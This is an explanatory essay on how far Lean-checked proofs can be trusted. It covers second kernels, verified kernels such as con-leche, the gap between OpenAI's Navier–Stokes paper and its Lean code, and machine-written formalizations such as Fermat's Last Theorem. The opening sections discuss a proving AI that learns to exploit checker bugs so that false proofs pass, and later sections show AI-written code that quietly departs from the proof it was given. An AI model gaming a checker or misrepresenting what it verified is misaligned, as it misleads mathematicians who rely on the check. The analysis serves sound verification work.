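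lean4lean illustrates the problem. Its treatment of inductive types is a port of the official kernel's, so it had the same bug with phantom parameters and would not have caught the Collatz disproof. Even kernels with no shared code may follow the same faulty description of Lean's rules or read the same incorrect export.

A deliberate search changes the calculation more fundamentally. People don't aim innocent errors at bugs, but an attacker may, and so may an AI system that keeps whatever attempts pass. A false proof can then pass both checkers if each has a bug that the searcher can find and the two can be exploited together. Suppose each checker has a one in five chance of having a findable bug. If the bugs are unrelated, the chance that both checkers have one is one in 25. If half of the first checker's bugs also occur in the second, then when the first has a findable bug, the chance that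 the second does too rises to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2, or 60%. The chance that both have one is then 0.2 × 0.6, or 12%, about one in eight.

The figures in the table are invented for illustration. The first two rows give the chance that a given invalid proof passes, and the last two give the chance that a searcher can find one that passes.

| Case | One checker | Two checkers |
|---|---|---|
| Accidental error, unrelated bugs | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
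| Accidental error, one-tenth overlap | 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in 10,000 |
| Deliberate search, unrelated bugs | 1 in 5 | 1 in 25 |
| Deliberate search, half of the bugs shared | 1 in 5 | About 1 in 8 |

If the checkers' bugs are unrelated, a second checker reduces the risk by a factor of 1,000 in the accidental case but only by a factor of five in the deliberate one. The last two rows somewhat overstate the risk, because a searcher can't always combine two bugs in one proof. Kumar's file worked because the expression that Lean's kernel skipped was in just the right place to exploit nanoda's bug.

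The calculation also suggests a reason for AI companies to keep one checker out of training and use it only on finished proofs. A prover that learns by trial and error against the official kernel may learn to exploit that kernel, but it gets no feedback on whether nanoda would also accept its invalid proofs. Nanoda is then closer to an independent test. A company that trains against both checkers loses much of this benefit.

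### Kernels with proofs of their own

Testing can find bugs in a checker but can't prove that none remain. Some programmers therefore write a checker together with a formal proof that it accepts only valid theorems.

Carneiro's lean4lean combines a formal description of Lean's type theory with a still incomplete proof that its code follows that description. On 1 August, the consistency part did not yet cover inductive types, where the Collatz bug was. De Moura thinks that completing the proof would have exposed the bug, because the missing check would have left a step that nobody could prove. In October he expected the work to take a few more months. Lean4lean closely resembles the official kernel, so a mistake found in one probably exists in the other. This makes lean4lean a weaker second checker, but it also makes verifying it more valuable.

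Con-leche is the first Lean kernel written in Lean with a finished consistency proof. Anthropic's Claude models wrote both the program and the proof, under heavy supervision by Breitner at the Lean Focused Research Organization. The main result is that every collection of definitions and theorems that con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, which translates each type into a set and each term into a member of that set. A true proposition becomes a set with one member, and `False` becomes the empty set. A proof of `False` would therefore be a member of the empty set, which is impossible, so con-leche can never accept one.

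The proof rules out programming mistakes in the checking algorithm, including the kinds of bug found in July. As Gödel's theorem leads one to expect, it assumes that the set theory it uses is consistent. It does not cover the compiler that turns con-leche into machine code or the runtime system that con-leche uses. On Mathlib, con-leche executes about 31% fewer instructions than the official kernel and finishes in about 100 seconds with eight threads, so speed is not an obstacle.

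To guard against faults in Lean's compiler and runtime, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into a Rust program called con-ron. He then used Aeneas, a tool for verifying Rust programs in Lean, to prove that con-ron follows con-leche's algorithm. A bug in Lean's compiler is unlikely to have an exact counterpart in Rust's, so de Moura recommends using both checkers. But con-ron uses the same algorithm and relies on the same consistency proof as con-leche, so a misunderstanding in the statement of that proof would affect both. Users of con-ron also have to trust that Aeneas represents Rust programs correctly.

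The official Lean kernel checked con-leche's consistency proof, so a soundness bug in that kernel could have let it accept an invalid proof. The argument therefore can't establish that Lean is reliable without already placing some trust in the kernel. But it would fail only if this particular proof exploited a kernel bug, which is a much narrower risk than some proof, somewhere, exploiting one. Since an AI system wrote the consistency proof, it is reasonable to recheck it with nanoda, like any other untrusted proof. Running con-leche on its own proof would add less, because a faulty con-leche might accept it.

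Somebody also has to read the statement of con-leche's consistency theorem. If its definition of "model" were wrong, the proof could be valid and still not show that con-leche is safe.

Earlier projects avoided some of these difficulties. *Verification of Milawa down to Machine Code* (Myreen, 2019) describes a proof about Milawa, a checker whose kernel has about 2,000 lines of Lisp. The proof connects the meaning of Milawa's logic to its inference rules, those rules to the Lisp program, and the program to the roughly 7,000 machine instructions that execute it. It therefore covers the compiler and runtime, which con-leche's proof leaves out. The proof was done in another proof assistant, HOL4, so Milawa was not used to verify itself.

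Candle, which Myreen and others presented in 2022, does something similar for HOL Light. It runs on CakeML, a programming language with a verified compiler, and its soundness proof in HOL4 also covers the machine code. HOL Light's simpler logic makes this easier than it would be for Lean. The proof still depends on assumptions about set theory and processor behavior.

Sozeau and colleagues' MetaCoq is a closer precedent for Lean, because Coq has a similar logic. In 2020 they presented a checker for most of Coq's core language and proved in Coq that it follows the rules. The checker did not cover the module system or one of Coq's mechanisms for universes. They also had to assume that every computation in the language eventually stops. This assumption implies that the logic is consistent, so by Gödel's theorem Coq can't prove it unless Coq is inconsistent. con-leche avoids this assumption by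 building a model in set theory, and relies on assumptions about sets for the necessary logical strength.

### Whether Lean's kernel is too large

Hales begins his October 2026 assessment of Lean with its logic. He cites a 1997 paper by Benjamin Werner that shows how to translate ordinary set theory into a type theory like Lean's. A version of that type theory also translates back into set theory with inaccessible cardinals added. Hales thinks this gives mathematicians some reassurance that they can move between the two systems without losing what they have proved.

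That answers a worry about Lean's foundations, but the faults of 2026 were in its code. In the Collatz bug, for example, the code omitted a check that Lean's theory requires. Paulson accordingly criticizes the kernel's size. In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (Machine Logic), he says he isn't gloating, because people have found soundness bugs in Isabelle too and might find a terrible one tomorrow. In a passage quoted on Hacker News, he complains that only systems with proof objects "seemingly need to put everything into the kernel". HOL Light builds even recursive functions and inductive types outside the kernel, from simpler principles.

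Paulson's argument fits the evidence about where Lean's bugs came from, but moving features out of the kernel has drawbacks. Lean's kernel can evaluate a function directly, while HOL Light has to justify each step with basic rules, which can be slow. Lean also stores proofs, which made it possible to run nanoda on the Collatz disproof, and the current version of nanoda rejects that disproof.

Other critics go too far. *Human Peer Review over Proof Assistants*, a June 2026 post that describes itself as a summary of a conversation with Claude, correctly says that Lean 4 has a worse soundness record than Lean 3. It also says that nobody has replaced Lean 3's external checkers, although nanoda already existed, and it dismisses formal verification of mathematics as "snake oil". On Xena, Buzzard rejects both this kind of dismissal and the view that Lean code makes a paper definitely correct.

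A kernel bug is a much smaller worry than a wrong definition or a missing hypothesis in an ordinary proof by a careful author. But if an AI generates a proof of a famous conjecture, it is rational to run several current checkers that share as little code as possible, since this takes only computing time. Lean's developers also seem to accept part of Paulson's criticism. Arthur Adjedj is reworking the official kernel and developing simpler ones, so that people have less code and fewer rules to verify.

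## When the checked proof is not the published proof

A result can pass every check described so far while the paper that announces it remains unchecked. AI companies usually publish a paper in ordinary language together with Lean code, and the kernel checks only the code. The two may contain different arguments, because an AI system whose task is to produce code that Lean accepts can succeed without following the paper's proof. Readers may still assume that the arguments are the same, especially if the system wrote the code by translating the paper.

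Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, distinguish two tasks that are both called autoformalization. In the first, somebody has already written a faithful formal statement, and an AI system has to turn a written proof of it into a formal one. The system succeeds if Lean accepts the code without `sorry` or extra axioms. The second task is to translate an entire text so that every definition, lemma and argument keeps its meaning. This is much harder, but only such a translation would show that the written proof is correct.

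### Two small examples

Bastounis and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra two short proofs and asked it to write each one in Lean. One was a proof that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The theorem is true, but the proof had two errors. It factored the polynomial as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which is −1 at *x* = 0, where the polynomial is 1. It also claimed that neither factor is negative, but *x* − 1 is negative whenever *x* is below 1.

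The correct factorization is (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), and neither of these factors is negative when *x* is at least −1. The model found it and returned a valid Lean proof. A proof of this kind needs only a few lines:

```
theorem cubic_factor (x : ℝ) :
    x ^ 3 - x ^ 2 - x + 1 = (x - 1) ^ 2 * (x + 1) := by
  ring

theorem cubic_nonneg (x : ℝ) (hx : -1 ≤ x) :
    0 ≤ x ^ 3 - x ^ 2 - x + 1 := by
  rw [cubic_factor]
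  exact mul_nonneg (sq_nonneg (x - 1)) (by linarith)
```

The tactic `ring` proves algebraic identities, and it would have failed on the original factorization. Lean correctly accepts this code, but a person who heard that "the proof was checked in Lean" would wrongly conclude that the original proof was correct.

In the other example, the written proof was correct. The theorem is that if *A* is a symmetric matrix, the trace of *A*² (the sum of its diagonal entries) is never negative. A symmetric matrix is a square grid of numbers in which the entry *aᵢⱼ* in row *i* and column *j* always equals *aⱼᵢ*. The written proof changes coordinates so that *A* has its eigenvalues on the diagonal and zeros everywhere else. The trace of *A*² is then the sum of the squared eigenvalues.

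The model's Lean proof works directly with the entries of *A*, without changing coordinates. The trace of *A*² is the sum of all the products *aᵢⱼaⱼᵢ*, and because *A* is symmetric, each product is a square. For the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (2, 1), whose eigenvalues are 3 and −1, the written proof adds 9 + 1 and the Lean proof adds 1 + 4 + 4 + 1. Both give 10, but the Lean proof does not use eigenvalues, so checking it does not verify the change of coordinates on which the written proof depends.

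The AI system uses the written proof as a guide and revises its code until Lean accepts it. If the written proof contains an error, a faithful translation can't compile, so the system can finish only by departing from the written proof. If the written proof is correct, the system may still find an easier one. Each example comes from a single exchange with a chatbot, so the examples show that such substitutions happen but not how often. The model's proof was better than the one it was given, so it would also have served a user who only wanted to know whether the polynomial is ever negative.

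### The Navier–Stokes announcement

Engineers use the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow to design aircraft and forecast the weather. Mathematicians did not know whether a smooth flow in three dimensions always stays smooth or can "blow up", meaning that its speed grows without limit in a finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this question one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million.

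On 8 September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a blowup in a fluid that starts at rest and is driven by a smooth external force. The fluid forms a vortex that spirals inward and stretches out, speeding up as it narrows, while its total energy stays finite. The difficulty was to achieve this without an infinite force. Near the blowup, the terms for acceleration, pressure and friction become enormous, and they have to cancel so precisely that the remaining force is still smooth.

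The written proof and the formal one came from different models. An unreleased model found the written proof. OpenAI ran copies of the model in groups and gave different groups different versions of the problem. The group that succeeded had about 10,000 copies working at once and found its proof about 88 hours after the first copies started. GPT-6 Astra, a less capable model, then spent 17 hours writing and checking the Lean code.

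The written proof is 166 pages long. According to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), mathematicians believed it was technically correct but found it very hard to read. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) attributed their confidence to the Lean check. OpenAI said it did not intend to claim the prize.

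Mathematicians have since raised two largely unrelated objections: that the theorem answers the wrong question, and that the Lean code does not support the paper.

### Whether the theorem answers the prize problem

The mathematician Charles Fefferman's official description of the problem allows a solver to prove any one of four statements. In the table, a "periodic" flow repeats in every direction, like a wallpaper pattern.

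| Statement | Space | External force | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Unbounded | None | Every smooth starting flow has a solution that stays smooth forever |
| B | Periodic | None | The same as A, for periodic flows |
| C | Unbounded | Allowed | Some smooth starting flow and smooth force have no such solution |
| D | Periodic | Allowed | The same as C, for periodic flows |

OpenAI's *NavierStokesAndEuler* repository, which contains the Lean code, describes formal proofs of C and D. C is the statement that, for every positive viscosity (a measure of a fluid's internal friction), some smooth starting flow and smooth force have no solution that stays smooth forever with bounded energy. D is the periodic version, which has no condition on energy.

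People outside OpenAI have confirmed that the proof of this formal statement is valid, if de Moura's account of the community's homemade checkers is right. He named neither the checkers nor the people who ran them, but anyone can repeat the test by following the repository's instructions for Comparator. No mathematician seems to have disputed that the formal statement matches C, and Howlett writes in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that the result unambiguously solves the problem as the Clay Institute worded it.

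The objection is to the wording itself. Most experts who worked on the problem wanted to know whether a fluid can blow up with no external force. C does not answer this, because A and C could both be true. A fluid might always stay smooth when left alone and still blow up under a carefully designed force. OpenAI's theorem therefore leaves A and B open.

On 17 September three mathematicians posted a proof that OpenAI's method can't work without the force. Howlett quotes Luis Silvestre of the University of Chicago, who says that "the Clay problem is settled" but the main problem for the equations is not. Diego Córdoba, who helped develop the approach that uses a force, defends it by arguing that every fluid we know of is under some external force. That is a fair reason to include forces in the problem, but OpenAI's force is so contrived that nothing in nature would produce it.

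This dispute resembles the one about Erdős problem 124, where Aristotle proved what Erdős had published, but perhaps not what he meant. Even if OpenAI's formal statement matches C exactly, people can still disagree about whether C was the right question to ask, and checking the proof in Lean would not settle that disagreement.

### Whether the paper and the code agree

In a study published on 6 October, Bastounis and colleagues compared two estimates in OpenAI's paper with their closest counterparts in the Lean code and found that both differed. An estimate is an inequality that limits how large a quantity can be, and proofs about fluids consist largely of estimates.

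One of them is equation (8.19). It concerns a function *F* of two variables that repeats in both directions. *N* stands for the rate of change in one fixed direction, so *N*⁻¹*F* is the function whose rate of change in that direction is *F*. Write ‖*G*‖ᵣ for the largest size that a function *G* or any of its derivatives up to order *r* reaches. For each *m*, the two versions are

- paper: ‖*N*⁻¹*F*‖ₘ ≤ *C* · ‖*F*‖ₘ₊₄
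- Lean: ‖*N*⁻¹*F*‖ₘ ≤ *K* · ‖*F*‖ₘ₊₅

where *C* and *K* are constants that may depend on *m*. The Lean version needs control of one more derivative of *F*, which makes it strictly weaker. The difference comes from how each proof adds up waves:

1. *F* is a sum of waves, one for each pair of whole numbers *k* = (*k*₁, *k*₂). Waves with large |*k*| oscillate quickly. If the first *r* derivatives of *F* are bounded, the size of wave *k* is at most a constant times (1 + |*k*|)⁻ʳ.
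2. To undo *N*, one divides each wave by a number that can be close to zero. This makes wave *k* larger by a factor of at most a constant times 1 + |*k*|.
3. Taking *m* derivatives multiplies it by at most a constant times (1 + |*k*|)ᵐ.
4. With *r* = *m* + 4, wave *k* then contributes at most a constant times (1 + |*k*|)⁻³. In two dimensions the sum of these contributions is finite, because any power below −2 is enough.

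The Lean proof uses *r* = *m* + 5 and gets the power −4, which also gives a finite sum. The paper's short argument seems sound, given its bound for the second step, but Lean never checked the estimate that the paper states.

The other mismatch, at equation (10.19), involves a different argument as well as a different result. It belongs to a proof that the solution is unique. The main theorem needs such a proof because OpenAI constructs one solution that blows up, and there might be another, with the same starting flow and the same force, that stays smooth. The proof takes the difference *w* between two solutions and shows that it is zero. Along the way it has to limit the effect of pressure on *w* in a shell around a large ball of radius *R*. The two limits are

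- paper: (*C*/*R*) · [(*B* + 1)*B*^(1/2) + *R*^(−3/4)*B*^(3/4)]
- Lean: *C* · [(*B*^(1/2) + 1)(*A*/*R* + 1/*R*²) + *R*^(−7/4)*B*^(3/4)]

Here *B* measures the size of *w*, and *A* the size of the derivatives of *w*, in a region of radius roughly *R*. The last terms of the two limits agree, but the Lean limit also depends on *A*, and the paper's limit does not follow from it.

*A* appears because the Lean proof uses a different argument from the paper's. The paper cites a known theorem about Riesz transforms, the operations that recover the pressure from the velocity. The Lean proof uses only a special case that is much easier to prove, and compensates with an inequality that involves derivatives. This may have been less work, because Lean code has to include or import the proof of a theorem that a paper can just cite.

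The Lean version is stronger in one respect, since it holds at every moment and the paper's holds only at "almost every" moment. Another file in the code contains a third version of the estimate. Lean checks its proof, but the proof of the main theorem never uses this version.

Bastounis and colleagues make no claim about whether OpenAI's paper is correct. They expect it to contain more mismatches and predict the same for a companion paper on the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction, though they have not examined that paper carefully. They also asked GPT-6 Astra about each of the two estimates, in words that already suggested a mistranslation, and it described each mismatch in just over three minutes. Leading questions can produce false alarms, but for both estimates the study quotes the Lean code and traces the differences in detail.

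The Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI suggested its models may have produced two distinct proofs. This hardly contradicts the study, since Hansen also thinks the Lean code solves the problem. The remaining dispute is mostly about what OpenAI led people to expect. Its repository offers formalizations of "the results presented in" the two papers, which is accurate if "results" means the main theorems, but not if it includes every lemma.

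The difference matters most to people who want to use the methods. Javier Gómez-Serrano, a mathematician at Brown University, told NPR that the proof could help the field after "some serious re-writing". Anyone who does the rewriting will work from the paper and have to check its estimates by hand, as in any unreviewed manuscript.

Publishing habits may widen the gap between the checked proof and the published one. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) observes that researchers now use Lean as a time-stamp to claim a theorem before writing it up in an explainable way. Tristan Buckmaster, whose work with Levent Alpöge on a related problem appeared hours before OpenAI's, held back one result because its Lean check had not finished. Authors who use the code mainly to establish a claim and the paper mainly to explain it have little reason to make the two match.

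### Why no program can guarantee a faithful translation

Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no AI system can translate mathematics faithfully in every case. They imagine a textbook with a numbered list of polynomials *p*(*n*, *x*₁, …, *x*ₖ). The author picks one and lets *n*₀ be the smallest natural number *n* for which *p* = 0 has no solution in natural numbers *x*₁, …, *x*ₖ. The author then sets *r* = 1/(*n*₀ + 1) and remarks that (*r* + 1)² = *r*² + 2*r* + 1.

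The equation is meaningful only if *n*₀ exists. For the polynomial *x*₁ + *x*₂ − *n*, no such number exists, because *x*₁ = *n* and *x*₂ = 0 is always a solution. A translator can still define *n*₀ with Lean's function for the smallest member of a set, which returns 0 when the set is empty. Lean then computes *r* = 1 and accepts the equation, even though the *n*₀ in the original sentence doesn't exist.

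A faithful translator would have to detect this and reject the input. But no program can decide for every polynomial on a suitable list whether *n*₀ exists, even with a device that determines whether any given program eventually stops. The proof of this impossibility builds on the negative answer to Hilbert's tenth problem, which asked for a method to decide whether polynomial equations have integer solutions.

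The result rules out a translator that always gives the right answer for an infinite list of specially chosen cases, which human translators can't do either. A program could still translate ordinary papers well and decline when it is unsure. In an ordinary paper, the author also normally has to show that a newly defined number exists, and a translator can require a formal proof of that.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

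The same uncertainty applies on a larger scale to the 722 manuscripts that OpenAI released in October 2026. On Xena, Buzzard estimated that about 45% came with Lean code, though his count of 290 theorems with code is closer to 40% of 722. About 38 of the 290 have code that does not state the paper's main theorem, which leaves about 250. For these, Lean can support the main theorem once people have checked the statement and the code, but it would still not show that the written proofs are correct.

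The sign error that led to the retraction of three papers is weak evidence that Lean code protects against such mistakes. None of the three had Lean code, but they shared the same error, so they count as roughly one event. About 55% of the papers had no Lean code, so an error that occurred at random would have affected that group more often than not.

A sign error in a paper with Lean code could also go unnoticed for longer. If the AI system that wrote the code silently corrected the sign, as GPT-6 Astra corrected the factorization, the theorem would pass every test and the paper would still contain the mistake. The paper would need a correction, not a retraction, but somebody would first have to find the error by reading the paper.

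### How to tie a paper to its code

The usual tool for connecting a written proof with a formal one is a blueprint, a detailed outline in ordinary mathematical language that gives, for each definition and lemma, the name of its Lean counterpart and the earlier results it uses. Software developed by Patrick Massot turns the outline into a web page with a dependency diagram and colours that show which parts are finished. People first used blueprints to divide up work. De Moura told the Simons Foundation that a mathematician on such a project is almost like a program manager who sets the architecture. Tao relied on many volunteers to formalize a theorem in combinatorics, and that project had a blueprint.

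An entry for the wrong factorization could look like this:

```
\begin{lemma}
  \label{lem:factor}
  \lean{cubic_factor}
  \leanok
  For all real $x$, $x^3 - x^2 - x + 1 = (x-1)(x+1)^2$.
\end{lemma}
```

The `\lean` line links the lemma to the Lean theorem `cubic_factor`, and `\leanok` marks it as finished. A program can confirm that a theorem of that name exists, but not that it matches the lemma. Here it doesn't, because the Lean version has the square on the other factor. A reader who follows the link sees the two formulas side by side and can spot the difference in seconds. A similar link at equation (8.19) would have put *m* + 4 next to *m* + 5.

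The links should also cover dependencies. Lean can list every theorem that a proof uses, so a program can compare this list with the one in the blueprint. If the paper's proof of the main theorem uses a lemma that the Lean proof does not, the two arguments differ. This test would reveal an estimate like the third one in OpenAI's code, which Lean checks but the proof of the main theorem never uses.

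A stricter method is to check the written proof one step at a time. Each step becomes a small formal statement of its own, with the earlier steps as assumptions. The faulty proof about the polynomial has two:

```
example (x : ℝ) :
    x ^ 3 - x ^ 2 - x + 1 = (x - 1) * (x + 1) ^ 2 := by
  sorry

example (x : ℝ) (hx : -1 ≤ x) :
    0 ≤ (x - 1) * (x + 1) ^ 2 := by
  sorry
```

Nobody can fill either gap, because *x* = 0 is a counterexample to both statements. A system that had to prove them could not have hidden the error by finding a better factorization. It might still prove a correct step in an unexpected way, but the paper's claim at that step would then be true.

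Both methods multiply the number of statements that someone must compare with the English. Suppose a long paper has 200 lemmas and important estimates, and an expert needs 15 minutes for each. The comparison would take 50 hours, whereas checking the main theorem alone might take an hour. Comparing the full arguments would take far longer. The Navier–Stokes proof has hundreds of thousands of lines of Lean, more than a thousand for each page of the paper.

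Writing the code now takes much less time. Cook (2026) recalls in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* how tedious it was until very recently. In 2005, Barendregt and Wiedijk estimated that one page of an undergraduate textbook took about a week. At that rate, 166 pages would take more than three years, whereas GPT-6 Astra needed 17 hours. But some of the time saved may come from its freedom to choose easier proofs. Following the paper at equation (10.19) would have required a formal proof of the theorem on Riesz transforms that the paper only cites.

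AI systems can also do some of the comparing, but not yet reliably. In spring 2026, Meta announced that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into about 500,000 lines of Lean, with other AI systems doing most of the checks for faithfulness. According to Bastounis and colleagues, Lean users soon disputed Meta's account. One of them, Jack McCarthy, looked at a book for which Meta claimed to have formalized 56% of the target statements, and he could not find a formalized statement without a fatal error.

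Authors could also write the paper from the finished Lean proof, as was done for Erdős problem 728. Bastounis and colleagues object that somebody would still have to check that the English matches the code, which they consider just as hard. But an error would be less serious, because a reader who found a faulty step could use a valid formal proof of the same argument to correct it. If the Lean proof were unrelated to the paper's argument, the reader would have to repair the step without that help.

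## Large formalizations written by machines

A few human teams formalized very long proofs before AI systems could, and each project took years. Two of these projects are a baseline for what AI systems did in 2026.

### Flyspeck and the Liquid Tensor Experiment

In 1998 Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which says that stacking spheres the way supermarkets stack oranges gives the highest possible average density (Bailey, 2026, *AI software completes a formal proof of Fermat’s Last Theorem*). The proof combined a long written argument with large computer calculations. After years of work, the referees reported that they were 99% certain it was correct but could not check all of the calculations.

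Hales started the Flyspeck project to remove the remaining doubt. It ran from 2003 to 2014 and took 20 work-years. The team found and corrected errors in the original text, but none that invalidated the theorem. Hales also reorganized the argument to make it easier to formalize. Flyspeck therefore established the Kepler conjecture without certifying the 1998 proof line by line, as OpenAI's code did for Navier–Stokes.

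The Liquid Tensor Experiment began because Peter Scholze of the University of Bonn was not certain that one of his own proofs was right. He had worked out the difficult proof in his head during one week in July 2019, as part of a project to rebuild the foundations of topology. Quanta Magazine's *Proof Assistant Makes Jump to Big-League Math* attributes his doubt to the proof's many moving parts. In December 2020 he publicly asked for a formal proof of the theorem, which he called perhaps his most important to date.

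Johan Commelin led the work in Lean. He posted small pieces of the proof on the Lean community's forum, and about a dozen mathematicians volunteered for the pieces they knew about, while Scholze answered questions. By the end of May 2021 they had finished the part that worried Scholze most, and they completed the theorem in 2022. De Moura's slides, *Machine-Checked Mathematics in the Age of AI*, report that the proof needed only minor corrections and that the team simplified it without fully understanding it.

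Both projects answered a real question about whether a proof was right, but there were few like them because they took so much work. As late as 2025, van Doorn said in Spektrum's *Beweisprüfer und KI* that a one-page textbook proof takes days or weeks to formalize, even if the library already has every concept it uses.

### Sphere packing in dimensions 8 and 24

The Kepler conjecture concerns how densely equal spheres can fill three-dimensional space. Maryna Viazovska solved the same problem in dimension 8 and, with collaborators, in dimension 24, and received a Fields Medal in 2022. In the Live Science opinion piece *AI just verified a proof that earned one of math's most prestigious prizes*, the mathematician Kit Yates describes how Gauss, an AI system from the startup Math, Inc., helped formalize both proofs in Lean.

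Mathematicians wrote the blueprint, planned the overall structure and made sure the right concepts were in place. Gauss filled in the rest. In dimension 8, Gauss did in days what the human contributors had expected to take months, and dimension 24 followed soon after. Comparing those days with Flyspeck's eleven years would exaggerate the progress, because Viazovska's argument is much shorter than Hales's and people had already done the planning.

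Lean users had questioned the quality of Gauss's code before. When its developers presented a proof of the prime number theorem in September 2025, Matthew Ballard wrote on the Lean community's chat forum that the code had "some monster proof bodies". He asked how much memory they could save by training the agents to state more of the steps as general lemmas. Adam Topaz asked how much of the code people had written or edited.

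### Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days

People contributed much less to Anthropic's project on Fermat's Last Theorem. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, they wrote the one-line statement of the goal, occasionally commented on priorities (for example, "Jacobian as a scheme sounds high priority"), and offered encouragement, but wrote no other Lean and no mathematics. The Claude agents built on earlier human work, including a published exposition of the proof, Mathlib, and 106 files that they adapted from two earlier Lean projects.

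The proof follows the argument from the 1990s:

1. Suppose that *aᵖ* + *bᵖ* = *cᵖ* for positive whole numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and a large prime *p*. These numbers define an unusual elliptic curve, called the Frey curve.
2. A theorem of Barry Mazur shows that a certain algebraic object attached to the curve, its mod *p* representation, does not break up into simpler pieces.
3. Andrew Wiles's argument, which starts from a theorem of Langlands and Tunnell, shows that the curve is modular. This means that it corresponds to a modular form, a function with a great deal of symmetry.
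4. Kenneth Ribet's theorem then produces a modular form of a kind so restricted that none exists. The original solution therefore can't exist either.

In Xena's *FLT* (2026), Buzzard notes that Anthropic's version of this argument works only for *p* ≥ 17. An earlier human formalization covers the smaller odd primes, because it handles all "regular" primes and the smallest irregular prime is 37.

#### How the agents worked

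The first attempts failed. Anthropic reports that the agents made some early progress but then lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. Slides from Meta (2026) describe related problems in its textbook project, where agents kept retrying the same strategy or gave up when they found something missing from the library.

Anthropic's team then switched to Prove2Me, a platform that the Anthropic researcher Tianyi Peng had developed with collaborators at Columbia University. DAPLab (2026), the Columbia laboratory involved, describes the platform's main idea as a single tree of statements linked by Lean proofs. Each statement is a "card", and an agent proves it from the statements below it, which other agents can prove at the same time. The platform keeps a plain-language description of each statement so that agents can find and reuse it.

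The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* concludes that only the platform changed between failure and success. Anthropic's account is consistent with this but does not describe a controlled comparison. The agents also had the earlier attempts to build on, which supplied about 7% of the final proof's lines, excluding boilerplate.

The successful run lasted from 7 to 17 August. It used about six billion output tokens and proved about 30,300 theorems, of which the final proof uses 29,511. The Next Web estimates that it would have cost Anthropic $300,000 at the public price of a comparable model. Buzzard's project on the theorem has £1 million in funding over five years, but it also has to contribute to Mathlib and produce a guide to the modern proof for human readers.

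Other agents usually checked whether a card was true before anyone tried to prove it, but they sometimes got this wrong. About an hour and a half before the end, one agent objected to a lemma, and the agent that had approved it found that it was false. In simplified form, the lemma was that two maps are equal if they become equal when each value is multiplied by a number *r*. This fails because different values can become equal after multiplication, just as the angles 10° and 190° both double to 20°.

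False lemmas like this one waste time but don't endanger the final theorem, because a card counts only once Lean has accepted its proof.

#### How people checked the result

The theorem needed further checks after Prove2Me marked it as proved, because the platform compiles each proof separately and assumes the statements it depends on. Two cards that relied on each other could therefore both pass, although neither had been proved. Anthropic's team recompiled every card outside the platform the next morning, and a day later built everything as one Lean project, which can't contain circular dependencies.

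That build also confirmed that the theorem uses only the three standard axioms, and it derived Mathlib's own statement of Fermat's Last Theorem. Anthropic then ran Comparator and a version of nanoda with small published changes to make it faster. Both accepted the proof.

Buzzard provided the main outside check. He compiled the code, ran Comparator and counted over 13.4 million lines. The Next Web reports that he also looked for attempts to exploit Lean. He asked an AI agent to flag every line that was not part of a definition or proof, then read the roughly 100 lines it returned, which defined a convenience tactic. The agent could have missed a suspicious line, but the Comparator run is separate evidence that no exploit affected the result.

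The project found no error in Wiles's proof. Buzzard had been 99.9% sure beforehand that the proof was correct, and he writes that mathematicians learn "essentially nothing" about the mathematics from the formalization. He considers it important because it shows that AI systems can now formalize thousands of pages of research literature.

### The Stacks Project

In November 2026 the company Axiom Math announced a formal version of the Stacks Project, an online reference work on algebraic geometry that Johan de Jong of Columbia University started in 2005. Mehta, in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics*, reports that Axiom's agents translated roughly 7,654 pages into about 16 million lines of Lean. The company gave the agents a loose structure and let them find many of their own tasks. At first, one of its Lean experts taught them what good code looks like.

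These figures and descriptions come from the company. UA.News' *AxiomMath announces verification of the Stacks Project* repeats them and names nobody outside the company who has checked the code. The formal version will also need updating, because the Stacks Project keeps changing. It has grown by about 650 pages since early in the pandemic, when it passed 7,000 pages (Martineau, 2022, *This Wikipedia of Algebraic Geometry Will Forever Be Incomplete. That’s the Point*).

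The company's total comes to about 2,100 lines of Lean per page. *M2F* (2026), which presents another system for translating textbooks, reports 153,853 lines for 479 pages of analysis, or about 320 per page. Some difference is to be expected, because algebraic geometry needs more background than analysis and Mathlib covers less of it. Repetitive code would also raise the number of lines per page, but the totals do not show how much of the difference it explains.

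The table compares the five projects. An asterisk marks information that comes only from the developers.

| Project | Time | Scale | What people did | Who confirmed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kepler conjecture (Flyspeck) | 2003–2014 | About 20 work-years | All the formalization, with conventional automation | The project team, using HOL Light and Isabelle |
| Liquid Tensor Experiment | 2020–2022 | One research theorem and its background | All the formalization | The project team, using Lean |
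| Sphere packing, dimensions 8 and 24 | Days for the AI system's share of dimension 8 | Two research theorems | Blueprint, structure and concepts | The project team, using Lean |
| Fermat's Last Theorem | 11 days* | 13.4 million lines, 29,511 main theorems* | Goal statement and occasional priorities* | Buzzard, using Lean and Comparator; Anthropic, also using nanoda* |
| Stacks Project | Not stated | 7,654 pages, about 16 million lines* | Loose structure and early guidance on style* | Axiom Math, using Lean* |

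### When the definitions are the product

The proof of Fermat's Last Theorem defines many advanced objects, but a mistake in one of those definitions would not affect the final theorem, because its statement uses only whole numbers, addition and powers, all of which Mathlib defines. If an agent had defined modular curves incorrectly and still reached that statement, it would still have proved the right theorem, though by an unusual route. The same applies to the 17-million-line proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, whose statement is already in Mathlib.

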